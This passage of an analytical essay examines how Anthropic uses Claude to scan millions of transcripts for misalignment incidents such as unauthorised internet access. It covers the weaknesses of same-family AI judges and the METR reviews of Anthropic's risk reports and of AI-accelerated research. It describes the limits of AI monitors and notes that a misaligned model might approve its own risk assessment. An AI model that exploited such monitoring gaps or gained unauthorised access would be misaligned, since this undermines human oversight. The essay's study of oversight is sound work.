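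The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

A person reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would need more than 75 years of full-time work. Without Claude, nobody would have read most of them. The transcripts are also better evidence than the claims agents' monthly report, because they record what the models did and anyone at Anthropic who doubts a verdict can read the transcript.

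Claude's findings deserve more trust than its all-clears, because a person can read a transcript it flags and decide, but people can check only a few of the millions it clears. Even if a random sample of 300 cleared transcripts had nothing wrong in them, tens of thousands of the rest could still be bad.

A better test is whether the scan catches incidents that people already know about. It caught all four. A scan that catches 47% of such incidents would catch all four only about 5% of the time, so this one probably catches at least half of incidents like these. But all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of incidents. Anthropic could learn more by planting varied examples among the transcripts and counting how many Claude finds.

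Critics also object to judges from the same model family because AI judges tend to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, as Goel and colleagues found. Anthropic has taken up part of this criticism by including an evaluation of *self-preference*, a model's tendency to favour its own work, in the Opus 4.6 system card. But even an impartial judge could share the other model's blind spots and fail to flag a shortcut that both models treat as normal.

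Such judges can still be useful. In Song's experiment, a fresh session of a model found more than a third of the errors planted in that model's own work, and a human reviewer with little time might well have found fewer. A company should take such a judge's findings seriously but not assume they are complete.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Specific objections from Claude could be useful, because readers can check them against the argument. Its approval would be much less useful, since a misaligned model would probably approve too.

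### What METR could see

The first of METR's two assessments that autumn was fairly limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions before publication.

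They thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

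This agreement is less comforting than it sounds, because the models' capabilities are growing. If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot yet do much harm, that assessment depends heavily on measuring what they can do. Anthropic was worried about those same measurements when it let Opus 4.6 debug its own tests.

METR had much more access for its second assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. METR mostly used them to analyse data, so even this outside check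 may have relied partly on Claude.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
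| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

If Anthropic's scores were always five points too high, the error would cancel out when calculating the rate of progress, but an error that changed over time would distort the rate. For example, if earlier test software had more bugs that held scores down, fixing them would look like faster progress. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

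METR could partly guard against this with evidence other than test scores, such as the interviews and the data on computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, which limited how much it could measure for itself.

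The assessment could have come out differently. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. He also points out that someone who looked only at publicly released models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The evidence for a sustained acceleration came from models that only insiders could test.

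### What reached the public

Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

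A reader as sceptical as Milgrom's buyer might have guessed that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant a figure close to 2, but most readers probably found it reassuring. There is no sign that Claude was responsible for the wording. The public depended on Anthropic for this figure much as Anthropic depends on its models for other figures, and the company had its own reasons for choosing one true description over another.

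The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought from her own reading that Anthropic had crossed it.

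The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind the November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, since anyone doing AI research could use an account of what speeds it up. Withholding the information also benefits a company with competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration mattered.

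METR's agreement with Anthropic made the redactions less damaging by letting METR disclose that they existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where something is missing. They still have to take METR's word for what the evidence shows, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report worth having on these terms. He suggests that Congress should subpoena the full version.
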